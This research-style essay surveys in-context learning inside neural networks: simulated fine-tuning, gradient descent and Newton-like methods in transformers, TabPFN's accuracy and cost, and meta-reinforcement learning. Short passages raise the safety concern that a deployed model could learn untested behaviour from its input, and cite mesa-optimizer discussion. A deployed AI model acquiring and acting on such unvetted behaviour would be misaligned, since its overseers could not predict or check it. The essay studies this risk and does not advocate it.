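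A model with 125 million parameters contains about 163,000 rows of 768 weights. At 6.4 million parameters per row, the forward pass alone would need about a trillion. Panigrahi and colleagues likewise estimate that this design would need trillions of parameters.

The simulator stores the auxiliary model's weights in extra tokens at the start of the context, called prefix embeddings. An attention score is a dot product, so the simulator can multiply the current token by the rows of weights in the prefix without copying them first. A 768-dimensional dot product then needs only one attention module, with 1.7 million parameters. Each prefix token has 3,072 numbers and holds four rows of weights, so 192 tokens store one 768 × 768 matrix.

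The clearest further saving comes from the step that combines the results of the attention heads. A general matrix for this step would have 9.4 million entries, but the results arrive in a regular pattern, so several smaller matrices with about 0.8 million entries in total can replace it. This reduces the number of entries by roughly a factor of 12, the number of heads, without losing accuracy.

Other ways of shrinking the simulator make the gradient less exact. The simulator would need at least two attention layers and a feedforward network to calculate the full gradient of an attention layer, but it needs only one attention layer if it ignores how the attention scores would change. For layer normalisation, which rescales a token's activations, the simulator applies the operation to two slightly different inputs and estimates the gradient from the difference between the results. Panigrahi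 and colleagues say that an exact simulator would be "orders of magnitude larger".

With these methods, a simulator with fewer than 2 billion parameters can fine-tune a 125-million-parameter model in one forward pass. The ratio between the two sizes does not rise as the auxiliary model grows:

| Auxiliary model | Simulator | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 1.2 billion | 9.6 |
| 350 million | 3.4 billion | 9.7 |
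| 1.3 billion | 10.8 billion | 8.3 |
| 2.7 billion | 21.8 billion | 8.1 |

These figures also give a rough estimate of run-time overhead. Explicit fine-tuning takes about three multiply-adds per weight for each training token, one to run the model and two to find the gradient, or about 375 million per token for the smallest auxiliary model. The simulator uses each of its 1.2 billion parameters about once per token, and computing its attention scores adds several hundred million operations. On a long text, the simulator therefore probably needs about five times as many operations as explicit fine-tuning. The ratio is higher on a short text because the simulator also has to process the prefix tokens.

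The simulated training works nearly as well as explicit fine-tuning. Panigrahi and colleagues report average gains of 4 to 16 percentage points over the unmodified 125-million-parameter model. Across seven text-classification tasks, average accuracy with no worked examples rose from 68.6% to 72.0%, compared with 73.2% for explicit fine-tuning. With 32 examples, it rose from 50.5% to 76.4%, a gain above the reported range, compared with 74.6% for explicit fine-tuning. This gain is large partly because the unmodified model did much worse with 32 examples in its prompt than with none.

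Panigrahi and colleagues also worry that a deployed model could learn untested behaviour from the text it receives. They write that this concern had "felt minor due to efficiency considerations", because earlier inner models had to be tiny compared with the simulator. Their construction removes much of that reassurance by allowing a larger inner model relative to the simulator. It does not show that training would produce such a simulator, because they set its weights by hand and changed the standard architecture, for example by letting tokens in the training text attend to later ones.

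### Backpropagation in a grid of small recurrent networks

The overhead is much larger in an architecture that suits gradient descent less well. *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It* (Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2020) replaces every weight of a small neural network with a tiny LSTM. The LSTMs all share the same weights, but each has its own activations, which take over the role of the ordinary network's weights. The LSTMs pass signals forward to make a prediction and pass errors backward to improve it. Running the network therefore includes backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, which normally needs a separate routine.

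The design also addresses a shortage of memory. A recurrent network with *N* neurons has about *N*² weights but only *N* activations, so it has far more room to store a learning algorithm than to store what the algorithm learns. In one experiment, Kirsch and Schmidhuber reversed the proportions, using about 2,400 shared weights and 257,200 activations.

The LSTMs were first trained to imitate backpropagation. The resulting network learned to recognise handwritten digits with 90% accuracy, or 87% with an extra layer. On pictures of clothing, which the imitation training had not included, it reached 80%, or 76% with the extra layer. Ordinary gradient descent did better, probably because small errors in the imitation build up.

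An outer search also found a learning algorithm from scratch, using prediction accuracy over 500 digit images as the reward. The resulting algorithm learned faster than gradient descent at first, including on the clothing pictures, but gradient descent overtook it on longer runs. The search took 10,000 rounds with 1,024 candidates in each, or about 5 billion image presentations.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber say the computation required is proportional to *WN*², where *W* is the number of simulated weights and *N* is the size of each LSTM's state. They used *N* = 64 for the imitation and *N* = 16 for the algorithm found from scratch, so *N*² is 4,096 and 256 respectively. The actual overhead is higher because an LSTM has several matrices. With *N* = 16, each LSTM uses all 2,400 shared weights twice per image, which takes 4,800 multiply-adds for each simulated weight. Gradient descent on a single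 layer needs about two, so the overhead is roughly a factor of 2,400.

Linear attention can take a gradient step with an overhead between 1 and about 36, so the choice of architecture changes the overhead by two or three orders of magnitude. This supports Byrnes's view that a poor fit wastes a lot of computation, and also the commenter's reply that engineers can avoid most of that waste by choosing a suitable architecture. Some engineers build the inner gradient step directly into the network, as in test-time training layers.

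### What training finds in small transformers

*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) points out that training must solve a non-convex problem to find weights that carry out gradient descent, so a series of small improvements can stop short of the best solution. But according to *Context Collapse* (2026), the best possible single layer of linear attention does carry out one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which adjusts the step size separately for different directions in the data.

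Von Oswald and colleagues tested this by training a linear attention layer on random regression problems, never using the same problem twice and rewarding only accurate predictions. On 10,000 new problems, the layer's predictions almost exactly matched those of one gradient step with the best step size. The weights matched too. After a simple rescaling, a network that averaged the trained weights with the hand-set ones did as well as either. On inputs larger than those used in training, the layer and gradient descent got worse by the same amount.

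Trained networks with two or five layers did better than plain gradient descent run for one step per layer. Plain gradient descent uses the same step size in every direction, so if one input varies widely and another hardly at all, a step size that is safe for the first is far too small for the second. The trained networks closely matched a variant that shrinks the inputs along the directions where they vary most. Ten numbers were enough to describe the five-layer network: a step size and an amount of shrinkage for each layer.

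These experiments made the task easier by putting each input and its output in the same token. When von Oswald and colleagues used separate tokens, as in ordinary text, a two-layer network matched one gradient step instead of two. Its first layer apparently copied each output into its input's token, which left only the second layer to perform a gradient step. Training also took about ten times as long.

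Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argue that deeper transformers learn a second-order method that is much faster than gradient descent. Gradient descent is a first-order method, which uses only the slope of the error, while second-order methods also use its curvature, meaning how quickly the slope changes.

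The method that Fu and colleagues use for comparison is called iterative Newton. In the example above, the sum of the squared inputs is S = 1² + 2² = 5, and the best weight is 10 / 5 = 2. With many inputs S is a matrix, and dividing by it means finding its inverse. Iterative Newton starts with a rough estimate M of the inverse and repeatedly replaces it with:

2M − M × S × M

Starting from M = 0.1, the next values are 0.15 and 0.1875, approaching the true inverse of 0.2. The predictions for the query 3 then compare with those of gradient descent as follows:

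| Successive predictions (correct answer 6) | Gradient descent | Iterative Newton |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 5.625 |
| 4 | 5.625 | 5.977 |
| 5 | 5.813 | 5.9999 |

Gradient descent halves the remaining error at each step. Iterative Newton squares the remaining fraction of the error, so 1/2 becomes 1/4, then 1/16, then 1/256. Gradient descent would take 16 steps to match Newton's fifth prediction, which leaves 1/65,536 of the error.

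Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on problems with 20 inputs and up to 40 examples, and measured how good a prediction they could read out after each layer. From layer 3 to layer 9, each layer improved the prediction about as much as three Newton iterations. Some layers improved it as much as hundreds of gradient steps. In a harder test, where the data varied 100 times as much in some directions as in others, gradient descent needed 2,000 steps. The transformer still did about as well as 21 Newton iterations, which it could not have done with only one gradient step per layer.

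Fu and colleagues do not claim that the transformer runs exactly iterative Newton, because another method that uses curvature also matched the transformer. They also cite a 2024 result by Vladymyrov and colleagues that a variant of gradient descent can imitate iterative Newton and converge just as fast. Fu and colleagues disagree with von Oswald and colleagues less than the papers' titles suggest, since both groups found that networks with several layers correct for curvature. Akyürek and colleagues had found that small models behave like gradient descent and larger ones like the exact least-squares solution.

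Serial depth is a likely reason for this pattern, since a limited number of layers can more easily fit a few steps that each do a lot of computation than many simple ones. Fu and colleagues proved that *k* + 8 layers are enough for *k* Newton iterations, while the looped transformer of Giannou, Rajput and colleagues needed 13 layers for each iteration. An LSTM that Fu and colleagues trained on the same problems did only about as well as five Newton iterations. The LSTM also predicted recent examples better than early ones, probably because it has to compress everything it reads into a small state.

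The trained transformer still does far more arithmetic than necessary. Fu and colleagues found that 12 layers with 32 activations per token were enough to match least squares on these problems. By a rough count, this network takes about 15 million multiply-adds for 40 examples, while explicit code can find the exact solution with about 19,000. The network does about 750 times as much arithmetic, or about 100 times as much if the comparison accounts for the predictions it also makes after each earlier example. Most of its arithmetic goes into general-purpose matrices that explicit regression code does not need.

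Von Oswald and colleagues left softmax out of their main construction, but it suits a different task, logistic regression, which looks for weights that separate examples into two classes. In *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, Zhang and Cao (2026) measure error so that an example's influence on the gradient shrinks exponentially as the weights classify it more decisively. Softmax attention computes the same exponentials and divides them by their sum. If one example lies on the boundary between the classes and another is on the correct side with a margin of 2, their shares of the total are 88% and 12%. Each layer then performs exactly one step of *normalised* gradient descent, which divides the gradient by the total error so that the steps do not vanish as the fit improves.

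Zhang and Cao also proved that training can find this layer. They train a single layer to imitate one step of gradient descent, then apply that layer repeatedly. The layer learns normalised gradient descent even though its training targets come from ordinary gradient descent. Because those targets are themselves gradient steps, this is weaker evidence than von Oswald and colleagues' experiment that transformers discover gradient descent on their own. Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved in *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* that transformers can also approximate faster, second-order methods for logistic regression, with only a few extra layers for each large gain in accuracy.

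### What large language models do

Small transformers trained only on regression almost inevitably learn a regression algorithm. Language models train on ordinary text, which seldom consists of paired inputs and outputs. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that researchers had used evidence from specialised models to support a much broader claim about language models.

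Two of Shen and colleagues' objections are weaker than the others. The first is that von Oswald and colleagues' construction would make more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices zero for a model as wide as LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, while the real matrices have far fewer entries close to zero. But von Oswald and colleagues had already noted that only certain products of matrices need to match their construction, so quite different matrices could perform the same computation. The second is that the weights of another model, GPT-J, kept changing during training while its in-context learning stayed about equally good. This is not decisive either, because many settings of the weights can implement the same algorithm.

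Shen and colleagues' test of example order is more informative. Batch gradient descent gives the same result whatever order the examples are in. When they gave LLaMA-7B eight labelled news articles in ten different orders, its predictions varied considerably, and more than those of models fine-tuned with methods that can depend on the order, such as stochastic gradient descent. Some of this sensitivity comes from the architecture, because tokens in early examples cannot attend to later ones. The result rules out an exact match with batch gradient descent, but not an approximate version of it.

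Shen and colleagues then compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on the same one to eight examples. The two methods changed the model's most probable next words differently. Reordering the examples in the prompt changed these predictions less than switching to fine-tuning did. The results were similar when they fine-tuned only the value matrix of one layer, where von Oswald and colleagues' theory would place the inner model. They could not test every possible inner model, so one may exist elsewhere in the network.

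The most important difference is how well each method performs with only a few examples. On four classification tasks, fine-tuning reached accuracies of 36% to 49% with 8 examples and 65% to 75% with 512. Shen and colleagues report that prompts with only a few examples did about as well as fine-tuning with many more. They suggest that the model may use the examples to recognise a task it already knows, a possibility that Brown and colleagues had left open for GPT-3. If so, the result provides little evidence about how efficient an inner learner is when the task is new.

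Later work has strengthened the case that transformers *can* use gradient methods. Besides Zhang and Cao's proof, *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers may learn to classify in context by kernel gradient descent, which works with similarities between examples. *Context Collapse* also describes a rival explanation, in which the transformer averages over all the hypotheses that fit the examples. In 2025, Dherin, Munn and colleagues found an equivalence between examples and a weight change, but it can hold with or without gradient descent, so it does not favor either explanation. The hybrid strategy that Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues found that year fits Shen and colleagues' suggestion better, because it combines the examples with information stored in the weights.

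Depth also limits how much of in-context learning in large models plain gradient descent could explain. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers, so at one step per layer it could take at most 32 gradient steps in a forward pass. Shen and colleagues still got poor results when they fine-tuned on eight examples for 200 passes. If a language model learns a task well from eight examples, it must either use a faster method, as Fu and colleagues' transformers did, or rely heavily on what it learned in training.

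## TabPFN, a trained network that learns from tables in seconds

TabPFN is a transformer that learns from tables. A user might give it the age, blood pressure and diagnosis of 2,000 patients, along with the age and blood pressure of 100 new patients, and it predicts the new patients' diagnoses in one forward pass. On small tables, its predictions are usually better than those of the best hand-written methods, even when those methods have been tuned for hours. This is strong evidence that an inner learner can compete with explicit code. TabPFN is reportedly thousands of times faster, but most of that speed-up comes from skipping the tuning.

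The hand-written methods are mainly *boosted trees*. A decision tree sorts rows by a series of questions, such as whether a patient is over 60. Programs such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost build many small trees one after another, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

### Training on invented tables

TabPFN is short for Tabular Prior-data Fitted Network. A *prior-data fitted network* trains on datasets drawn at random from a *prior*, a probability distribution over the datasets it might encounter. Samuel Müller and colleagues introduced the idea in 2022, and the first TabPFN could handle 1,000 rows and 100 columns of numbers. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, published in *Nature* by Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), describes the version that made TabPFN widely known.

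Making TabPFN took two steps. First, a program generated artificial tables. For each table, it picked a size and created a random causal graph, a set of points joined by arrows that show which quantities affect which. It fed random numbers into the starting points and passed them along the arrows through randomly chosen functions, including small neural networks and decision trees, adding noise along the way. Some points became the table's columns, and another became the label, the quantity to predict. The program then made the table messier, for example by deleting some values.

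Next, gradient descent trains the transformer on these tables. The program hides the labels of some rows, and the transformer predicts them from the remaining rows. Hollmann and colleagues used about 130 million invented tables, each with up to 2,048 labelled rows, and trained for two weeks on eight consumer graphics chips.

After training, the weights stay fixed. The user supplies a real table, and the transformer treats its labelled rows as the examples in a prompt. Each layer compares the cells within a row and then the cells within a column. New rows can attend to labelled rows but not the reverse, so the network can save its activations for the labelled rows and reuse them for later predictions. Attention layers can carry out gradient descent on examples, but TabPFN is trained only to predict accurately, so it may have learned a different method.

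### Why the predictions are approximately Bayesian

Suppose the program invents only two kinds of table, in equal numbers. In kind A, 90% of the labels are "yes", and in kind B, 10% are. If the first label in a table is "yes", the table is of kind A with a probability of 90%. The chance that the next label is also "yes" is therefore:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

This is the answer from Bayes' rule, and a network can learn to give it without having the rule built in. Its training penalty for each prediction is −log *q*, where *q* is the probability it gave to the correct label. Over many tables that start with "yes", the average penalty is lowest if the network gives "yes" an 82% probability, because that is how often "yes" comes next.

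The same argument works for a prior with any number of mechanisms. If D is the set of labelled rows, x is a new row and y is its label, the ideal prediction is:

p(y | x, D) = Σ p(y | x, m) × p(m | D)

The sum runs over every mechanism *m* that the program could have used, each weighted by its probability given the labelled rows. There are too many possible causal graphs to compute this sum afresh for each table. TabPFN amortises the work by learning during training which patterns suggest which mechanisms, so it can then output an approximation directly for any table. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the training objective pushes the network's output towards the Bayesian prediction for the chosen prior. How close it gets depends on the network's size and training.

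### Results from 2025 to 2026

Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. On the 29 classification datasets, where the label is a category, TabPFN took an average of 2.8 seconds to learn and predict. They mainly compared it with AutoGluon, a program that tunes and combines many kinds of model, including boosted trees, and allowed AutoGluon up to four hours. They scaled the scores so that the best method on each dataset got 1 and the worst got 0, which can make small differences in accuracy look large. TabPFN averaged 0.939, AutoGluon 0.914, and CatBoost 0.752 with its default settings and 0.822 after four hours of tuning. On the 28 regression datasets, where the label is a number, TabPFN needed five minutes of tuning to beat AutoGluon's four-hour result.

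Hollmann and his coauthor Frank Hutter are affiliated with Prior Labs, which develops and sells later versions of TabPFN. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) raised the recommended table size to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns. *TabPFN-3* (2026) raised it to a million rows for tables with up to 200 columns. TabPFN-3 compresses each row into a single vector before comparing rows, a design taken from a rival network, TabICL.

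These systems are usually tested on TabArena (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a set of 51 datasets chosen by hand from 1,053. It ranks methods by Elo rating, as in chess. An untuned random forest, an older tree method, has a rating of 1,000, and a method rated 400 points above another should beat it on 10 datasets out of 11. In 2025, Erickson and colleagues found that pretrained networks did best on small datasets and that boosted trees were still strong contenders overall. By May 2026, untuned TabPFN-3 was ahead of tuned boosted trees even on the 15 largest datasets, which have 10,000 to 100,000 training rows.

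Prior Labs reports these results for all 51 datasets:

| Method | Elo | Fitting, seconds per 1,000 rows | Predicting, seconds per 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGluon 1.5, four-hour limit | 1,695 | 289 | 4.03 |
| TabPFN-3, untuned | 1,677 | 2.31 | 0.74 |
| TabICLv2, untuned | 1,599 | 4.02 | 0.38 |
| LightGBM, tuned and combined | 1,438 | 417 | 2.64 |
| CatBoost, tuned and combined | 1,420 | 1,658 | 0.65 |
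| XGBoost, tuned and combined | 1,379 | 693 | 1.69 |
| CatBoost, untuned | 1,371 | 6.83 | 0.08 |
| XGBoost, untuned | 1,215 | 1.94 | 0.12 |
| LightGBM, untuned | 1,189 | 1.96 | 0.14 |

"Tuned and combined" means trying about 200 settings and averaging the best models. Prior Labs has a commercial interest in these results, and two of TabArena's authors also worked on the *Nature* paper. But TabICLv2, from a different group, also beats every tuned boosted-tree method, so the success isn't limited to one company's network. AutoGluon is rated slightly higher, but that version includes an earlier TabPFN, so its rating can't be credited to boosted trees alone.

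### What the speed-up measures

Hollmann and colleagues report a 5,140-fold speed-up for classification, which is four hours (14,400 seconds) divided by 2.8 seconds. But four hours was the time limit they set for tuning, and fitting a single boosted-tree model takes far less time.

Tuning is slow because it repeatedly fits the same kind of model with different settings, such as the number and depth of the trees. In the TabArena results, tuning makes XGBoost's fitting time about 360 times longer. Untuned XGBoost takes 1.94 seconds per 1,000 rows. TabPFN-3 takes 2.31 seconds, about 20% longer, but is about three times as fast as untuned CatBoost.

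Even the untuned times cover several fits. TabArena fits eight copies of each boosted-tree model on different parts of the data. For TabPFN-3, Prior Labs followed the same procedure and then fitted the network once more on all the data. If the copies ran one after another, a single fit would take about a quarter of a second per 1,000 rows for both XGBoost and TabPFN-3.

TabPFN-3 is much more accurate than untuned XGBoost, so it still saves a lot of time for anyone who would otherwise tune. Its training has already done much of the work that tuning repeats for every dataset. Explicit code can benefit from amortisation too, through good default settings. For example, untuned CatBoost is rated almost as highly as tuned XGBoost and fits about 100 times faster.

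The methods also ran on different hardware, the boosted trees on eight ordinary processor cores and TabPFN on a graphics chip. This was reasonable, because Hollmann and colleagues found that a graphics chip did not help the boosted trees on such small datasets. But they also say that a graphics chip makes TabPFN's fitting 10 to 1,000 times faster. Without one, TabPFN's 2.8 seconds could become anything from 28 seconds to 47 minutes, and its speed-up over four hours of tuning would fall to between 5 and 514 times.

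By a rough count, TabPFN does far more operations than fitting decision trees, but a graphics chip gets through them quickly. For a table with 10,000 rows and 10 columns, fitting 100 trees, each six levels deep, takes about 60 million steps if the program handles every cell once per level. The 2025 TabPFN has about 7 million weights and by default puts two columns in each token, which gives about six tokens per row, including one for the label. If each token uses each weight once, a single pass takes about 420 billion multiply-adds, about 7,000 times as many operations as fitting the trees. The full count is higher because this estimate leaves out the attention scores and TabPFN averages four passes by default.

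TabPFN and boosted trees are different algorithms, so that ratio does not measure run-time overhead. Nobody has written TabPFN's algorithm as ordinary code, so its results cannot directly test Byrnes's prediction of a large slowdown. But there are signs that the network does unnecessary computation. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports that a version of TabPFN-3 with half of its 24 layers did nearly as well as the full network on eight medical datasets. On one set of hospital records, the smaller version scored 0.789 and the full network scored 0.792.

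### Time per prediction

TabPFN is weakest when a user needs many separate predictions from the same table. With 10,000 labelled rows and 10 columns, the 2025 version took 0.2 seconds to predict one new row, or 0.6 seconds without a graphics chip. CatBoost, a tree-based model, took 0.0002 seconds. Once fitted, it only has to follow a path through each of its trees, while TabPFN has to compare the new row with the labelled rows in every layer.

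At that rate, a user who predicts one row at a time uses up the four hours saved on tuning after about 72,000 predictions. A bank that checks millions of card payments would be better off with the trees.

Saving the activations for the labelled rows cut the core computation for a table of this size from 32 seconds to 0.1 seconds on an ordinary processor. TabPFN-3 stores less per row, and on an H100, a powerful data-centre chip, it can predict a row in 0.1 to 3 milliseconds when it handles 100 rows at a time.

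Prior Labs also offers *distillation*, which trains a small network or a set of trees to imitate TabPFN's predictions for one table. The distilled model runs on an ordinary processor in less than a millisecond and keeps most of the accuracy. It can't learn from a new table, because distillation doesn't copy TabPFN's learning algorithm.

### How many tables repay the training

Training pays for itself once the total time saved on later tables exceeds the time that training took. If training takes F hours, the old method takes r₁ hours per table and the new one takes r₂, the break-even number of tables is:

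n = F / (r₁ − r₂)

The 2025 TabPFN trained on eight graphics chips for two weeks, or 2,688 chip-hours. It saves almost four hours per table compared with a method that takes four hours to tune. If an hour on a graphics chip costs the same as an hour on an eight-core processor, TabPFN breaks even after about 670 tables (2,688 / 4).

For TabPFN-3, the training time has to be estimated. Prior Labs says that it trained on more than 8 trillion tokens, and the classification network has 53 million weights. At six operations per weight for each token, that comes to about 2.5 × 10²¹ operations. An H100 that sustains 400 trillion operations a second, which is an assumption, would need about 1,800 hours. The fitting times above then give these results for tables of 10,000 rows, again with equal hourly costs:

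| Comparison | Time saved per table | Tables needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 TabPFN and four hours of tuning | 4 hours | 670 |
| TabPFN-3 and tuned XGBoost | 1.9 hours | about 900 |
| TabPFN-3 and untuned CatBoost | 45 seconds | about 140,000 |
| TabPFN-3 and untuned XGBoost | none | never |

Graphics chips usually cost more per hour than ordinary processors. If they cost ten times as much, the first two figures rise about tenfold, to 6,700 and roughly 9,000. At that price, TabPFN-3 never breaks even with untuned CatBoost, because it fits only three times as fast. In both comparisons with untuned trees, the main benefit is better predictions.

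These figures also leave out experiments. Prior Labs trained about 100 other models to choose the settings for TabPFN-2.5. If the 2025 version had needed 100 extra training runs of the same length, its break-even number would be about 68,000 tables. Actual use is probably still well above that, since the TabPFN software had more than 3 million downloads by May 2026, although one user may download it many times.

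### Large tables and unfamiliar data

TabPFN's computation grows faster than the table does. For TabPFN-2.5, Prior Labs gives the cost for *r* rows and *c* columns as proportional to:

r² × c + r × c²

Each pass uses at most 500 columns, so *c* never exceeds 500. With many more rows than columns, the first term dominates, and doubling the number of rows roughly quadruples the work, compared with roughly doubling it for boosted trees. In TabPFN-3, the step that takes the most computation on large tables still grows with r² but no longer depends on the number of columns. One pass over a million rows takes about 107 seconds on an H100, and TabPFN-3 averages eight passes by default.

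The networks can handle tables somewhat larger than those they trained on. The 2025 version trained on at most 2,048 labelled rows at a time but worked well with 10,000. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) describes the published size limits as soft.

TabPFN has more difficulty with unfamiliar patterns, because the Bayesian argument for its accuracy applies only to tables that resemble the prior. Hollmann and colleagues expected boosted trees to do better on regression problems with many abrupt jumps. TabPFN-2.5 had trouble with rapidly oscillating patterns, so Prior Labs added more of them to the invented tables for TabPFN-3, which handles them well. Training TabPFN-2.5 on 43 real tables after the invented ones also improved it, which suggests that its prior had missed something about real data.

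Results on medical data are mixed. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* reports that XGBoost beat TabPFN-3 on two collections of intensive-care records, 0.819 to 0.792 on MIMIC and 0.792 to 0.759 on eICU. TabPFN-3 was ahead on four of the other six datasets, including those on diabetes and heart disease. Another 2026 study concludes, in the words of its title, that *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*. A mismatch with the prior may explain some of these results, but dataset size could matter too.

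People can change what TabPFN learns by changing the prior. Hollmann and colleagues describe this as programming by example, in which researchers generate datasets that show the behaviour they want and training finds an algorithm that produces it. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a rival model, Mitra, uses a different prior that mixes causal models with sets of decision trees.

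People also designed the attention across rows and columns, the preparation of the data before it reaches the network, and the final step in TabPFN-3 that predicts a category by finding similar labelled rows. Gradient descent found the weights within a design that already suited tables. Prior Labs also used an earlier TabPFN to help design TabPFN-2.5. They gave it the results of the 100 trial models, and it predicted which of 10,000 other combinations of settings were worth trying.

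## Reinforcement learning and planning inside a network's activations

In the comments on the 2021 essay, Byrnes named some learning procedures that should be a poor fit for a trained network. One is tree search, which simulates a line of moves, returns to the starting position and simulates another. Another is replay learning, which stores many past games and learns from them later. Byrnes asked whether training could get a plain LSTM to do something equivalent to tree search and, if so, "how inefficient will it be?" Byrnes guessed orders of magnitude, because an LSTM might only manage it by imitating a Turing machine.

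Both procedures belong to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards instead of from correct answers. Trained networks can do this within their activations, and some also plan ahead. So far they learn well only on tasks similar to the ones they were trained on. The one planning network that researchers have studied closely probably uses tens to thousands of times as much arithmetic to plan as an ordinary search program does.

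### Learning to play two slot machines

In a *two-armed bandit*, a problem named after slot machines, each arm pays out with a fixed probability that the player doesn't know. Suppose the player has 100 pulls, and the left arm has paid out twice in the first three while the right arm is untried. If every payout probability was equally likely at the start, the best estimate is (2 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 0.6 for the left arm and 0.5 for the right. The player should choose the left arm if only one pull remains. With 97 remaining, it's better to try the right arm, because it may pay out much more often and the player can switch back if it doesn't.

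In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained an LSTM with 48 units on the multi-armed bandit problem. They trained it on 20,000 games of 100 pulls, with new payout probabilities in each game. At each pull, the network received its previous choice, the resulting reward and the number of the pull. They then froze the weights and tested the network on 300 new games. It lost less reward than two standard hand-written methods, UCB and Thompson sampling. UCB gives a bonus to arms it has seldom tried, while Thompson sampling draws a plausible payout for each arm and picks the arm with the highest draw. The Gittins index, which is close to the best possible strategy, did better than the network. These results average the best five of 100 training settings.

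This method is called *meta-reinforcement learning*. Duan, Schulman and colleagues developed it at about the same time in *RL²* (2016). They let a recurrent network keep its activations from one episode of a task to the next, and trained it to maximize its total reward over all the episodes. The review *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this goal makes the network explore without explicit instruction, because what it learns early helps it earn more reward later.

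The outer algorithm used 2 million pulls to train Wang and colleagues' network, which then learned each new game within 100 pulls. It learns this quickly because the weights contain what all the games have in common. Another experiment shows how much this stored knowledge can help. The player has five pulls on eleven arms. One arm pays 5, nine pay 1, and the last pays between 0.1 and 1, an amount that reveals which arm pays 5. The network learned to pull the informative arm once and the best arm four times, for an average total of 20.55. A player who tries the other ten arms one by one until finding the best would average 11.

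This knowledge hurts performance when the games change. Wang and colleagues also trained networks on pairs of arms whose payout probabilities always added up to 1, so that each pull gave information about both arms. These networks did better than a network trained on independent arms when the arms were linked, but worse when the arms were independent.

The LSTM does about 10,000 multiply-adds per pull, while UCB does roughly 20 simple operations for two arms. The LSTM therefore does about 500 times as much arithmetic, but the difference hardly matters when either calculation takes microseconds. This ratio is also not a true measure of run-time overhead, because the two methods are different algorithms.

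Reinforcement learning does not always find the best algorithm that a network can run. On bandit problems with 50 arms and 500 pulls, Duan and colleagues' network earned an average reward of 438.9, compared with 457.6 for UCB and 463.7 for the Gittins index. When they trained the same architecture to copy the Gittins method's choices, it performed as well as that method.

### The debate over "spontaneous" learning algorithms

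Matthew Botvinick, one of Wang's coauthors, has said that these learning algorithms emerge spontaneously, and inevitably, when a network has a memory, reinforcement learning trains its weights, and the training tasks are related. Hubinger and colleagues had already called the two 2016 papers the closest existing research had come to producing mesa-optimizers. In 2020, a post about Botvinick's account started a long argument on a forum for alignment researchers.

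The main critic thought that the result followed from basic theory. A player who can't see which arm of a bandit is better has to use past rewards to choose, so any good policy must depend on history. Reinforcement learning usually finds a fairly good policy, so the critic argued that it isn't surprising when the trained network appears to learn, and that this isn't evidence that the network contains a search. The critic accepted that the network was running a learning algorithm in its activations, and objected only to readers changing their expectations because of it.

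Others asked why training would produce a second reinforcement learner inside the first. One answer was that the outer algorithm's updates may be too slow or inflexible to keep up with events within an episode. Another was that a specialised algorithm can be much more efficient than a general one. One participant cited a recurrent network that controls a robot hand and adapts to changes in the hand probably several orders of magnitude faster than further training could.

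According to the post, one of Wang and colleagues' experiments did point to an internal search. Each of two actions in the task usually leads to its own room, but one time in four it leads to the other action's room. One room gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. A player might take the second action, land in the first action's room by chance and get a reward. A simple learner would then repeat the second action because a reward followed it. A planner would switch to the first, as the trained network did, because that action is more likely to lead back to the same room.

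Wang and colleagues warned that this pattern has other explanations. The chances of reaching each room never changed between episodes, so the network could do equally well by remembering which room gave the reward and following a fixed rule for getting there. Behaviour in such a simple task can't show whether the network is following such a rule or searching.

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020) found that trained recurrent networks behave almost like an ideal Bayesian player, and that their internal states carry similar information to that player's. This supports one participant's view that the networks keep track of everything relevant in the history, which for a bandit means the wins and losses on each arm. Other participants had suspected that the networks only repeat whichever action was last rewarded.

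The critic's argument explains why a network has to use its history, but not how much computation this takes, which depends on the algorithm that training finds.

### Copying another algorithm's progress

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer to imitate a learning algorithm. They ran an ordinary reinforcement learning program on many tasks and recorded everything it did, from its first poor attempts to its final skilled ones. They then trained the transformer to predict each action from the preceding part of the record. A transformer given only a few moves can learn to copy the current level of skill, while one given several episodes can also learn how the play improves and continue improving on a new task.

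In Dark Key-to-Door, an agent in a 9 × 9 room has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door. The key and door can each be on any of the 81 squares, which gives 6,561 versions of the task. The transformer has 4 layers and an estimated 1.1 million weights. It needed two to four episodes of 50 steps each before it could learn well. Models trained on 18 versions or fewer learned nothing on new ones, while the best models had trained on more than 1,200.

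The transformer learned new versions of the task in fewer episodes than the program it had imitated. Part of the reason is that the original program pooled the experience of 100 copies of its agent running in parallel, so the data Laskin and colleagues recorded from any one copy show faster progress than that copy's own experience could have produced. But the transformer was also faster when the original program ran a single copy and the training data included only every tenth episode. The original program eventually reached slightly higher scores.

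The original program also had more to learn than the transformer. It began every task with random weights and had to learn how to move around the room as well as where to go. The transformer had already learned how the game worked, so it only had to find two squares.

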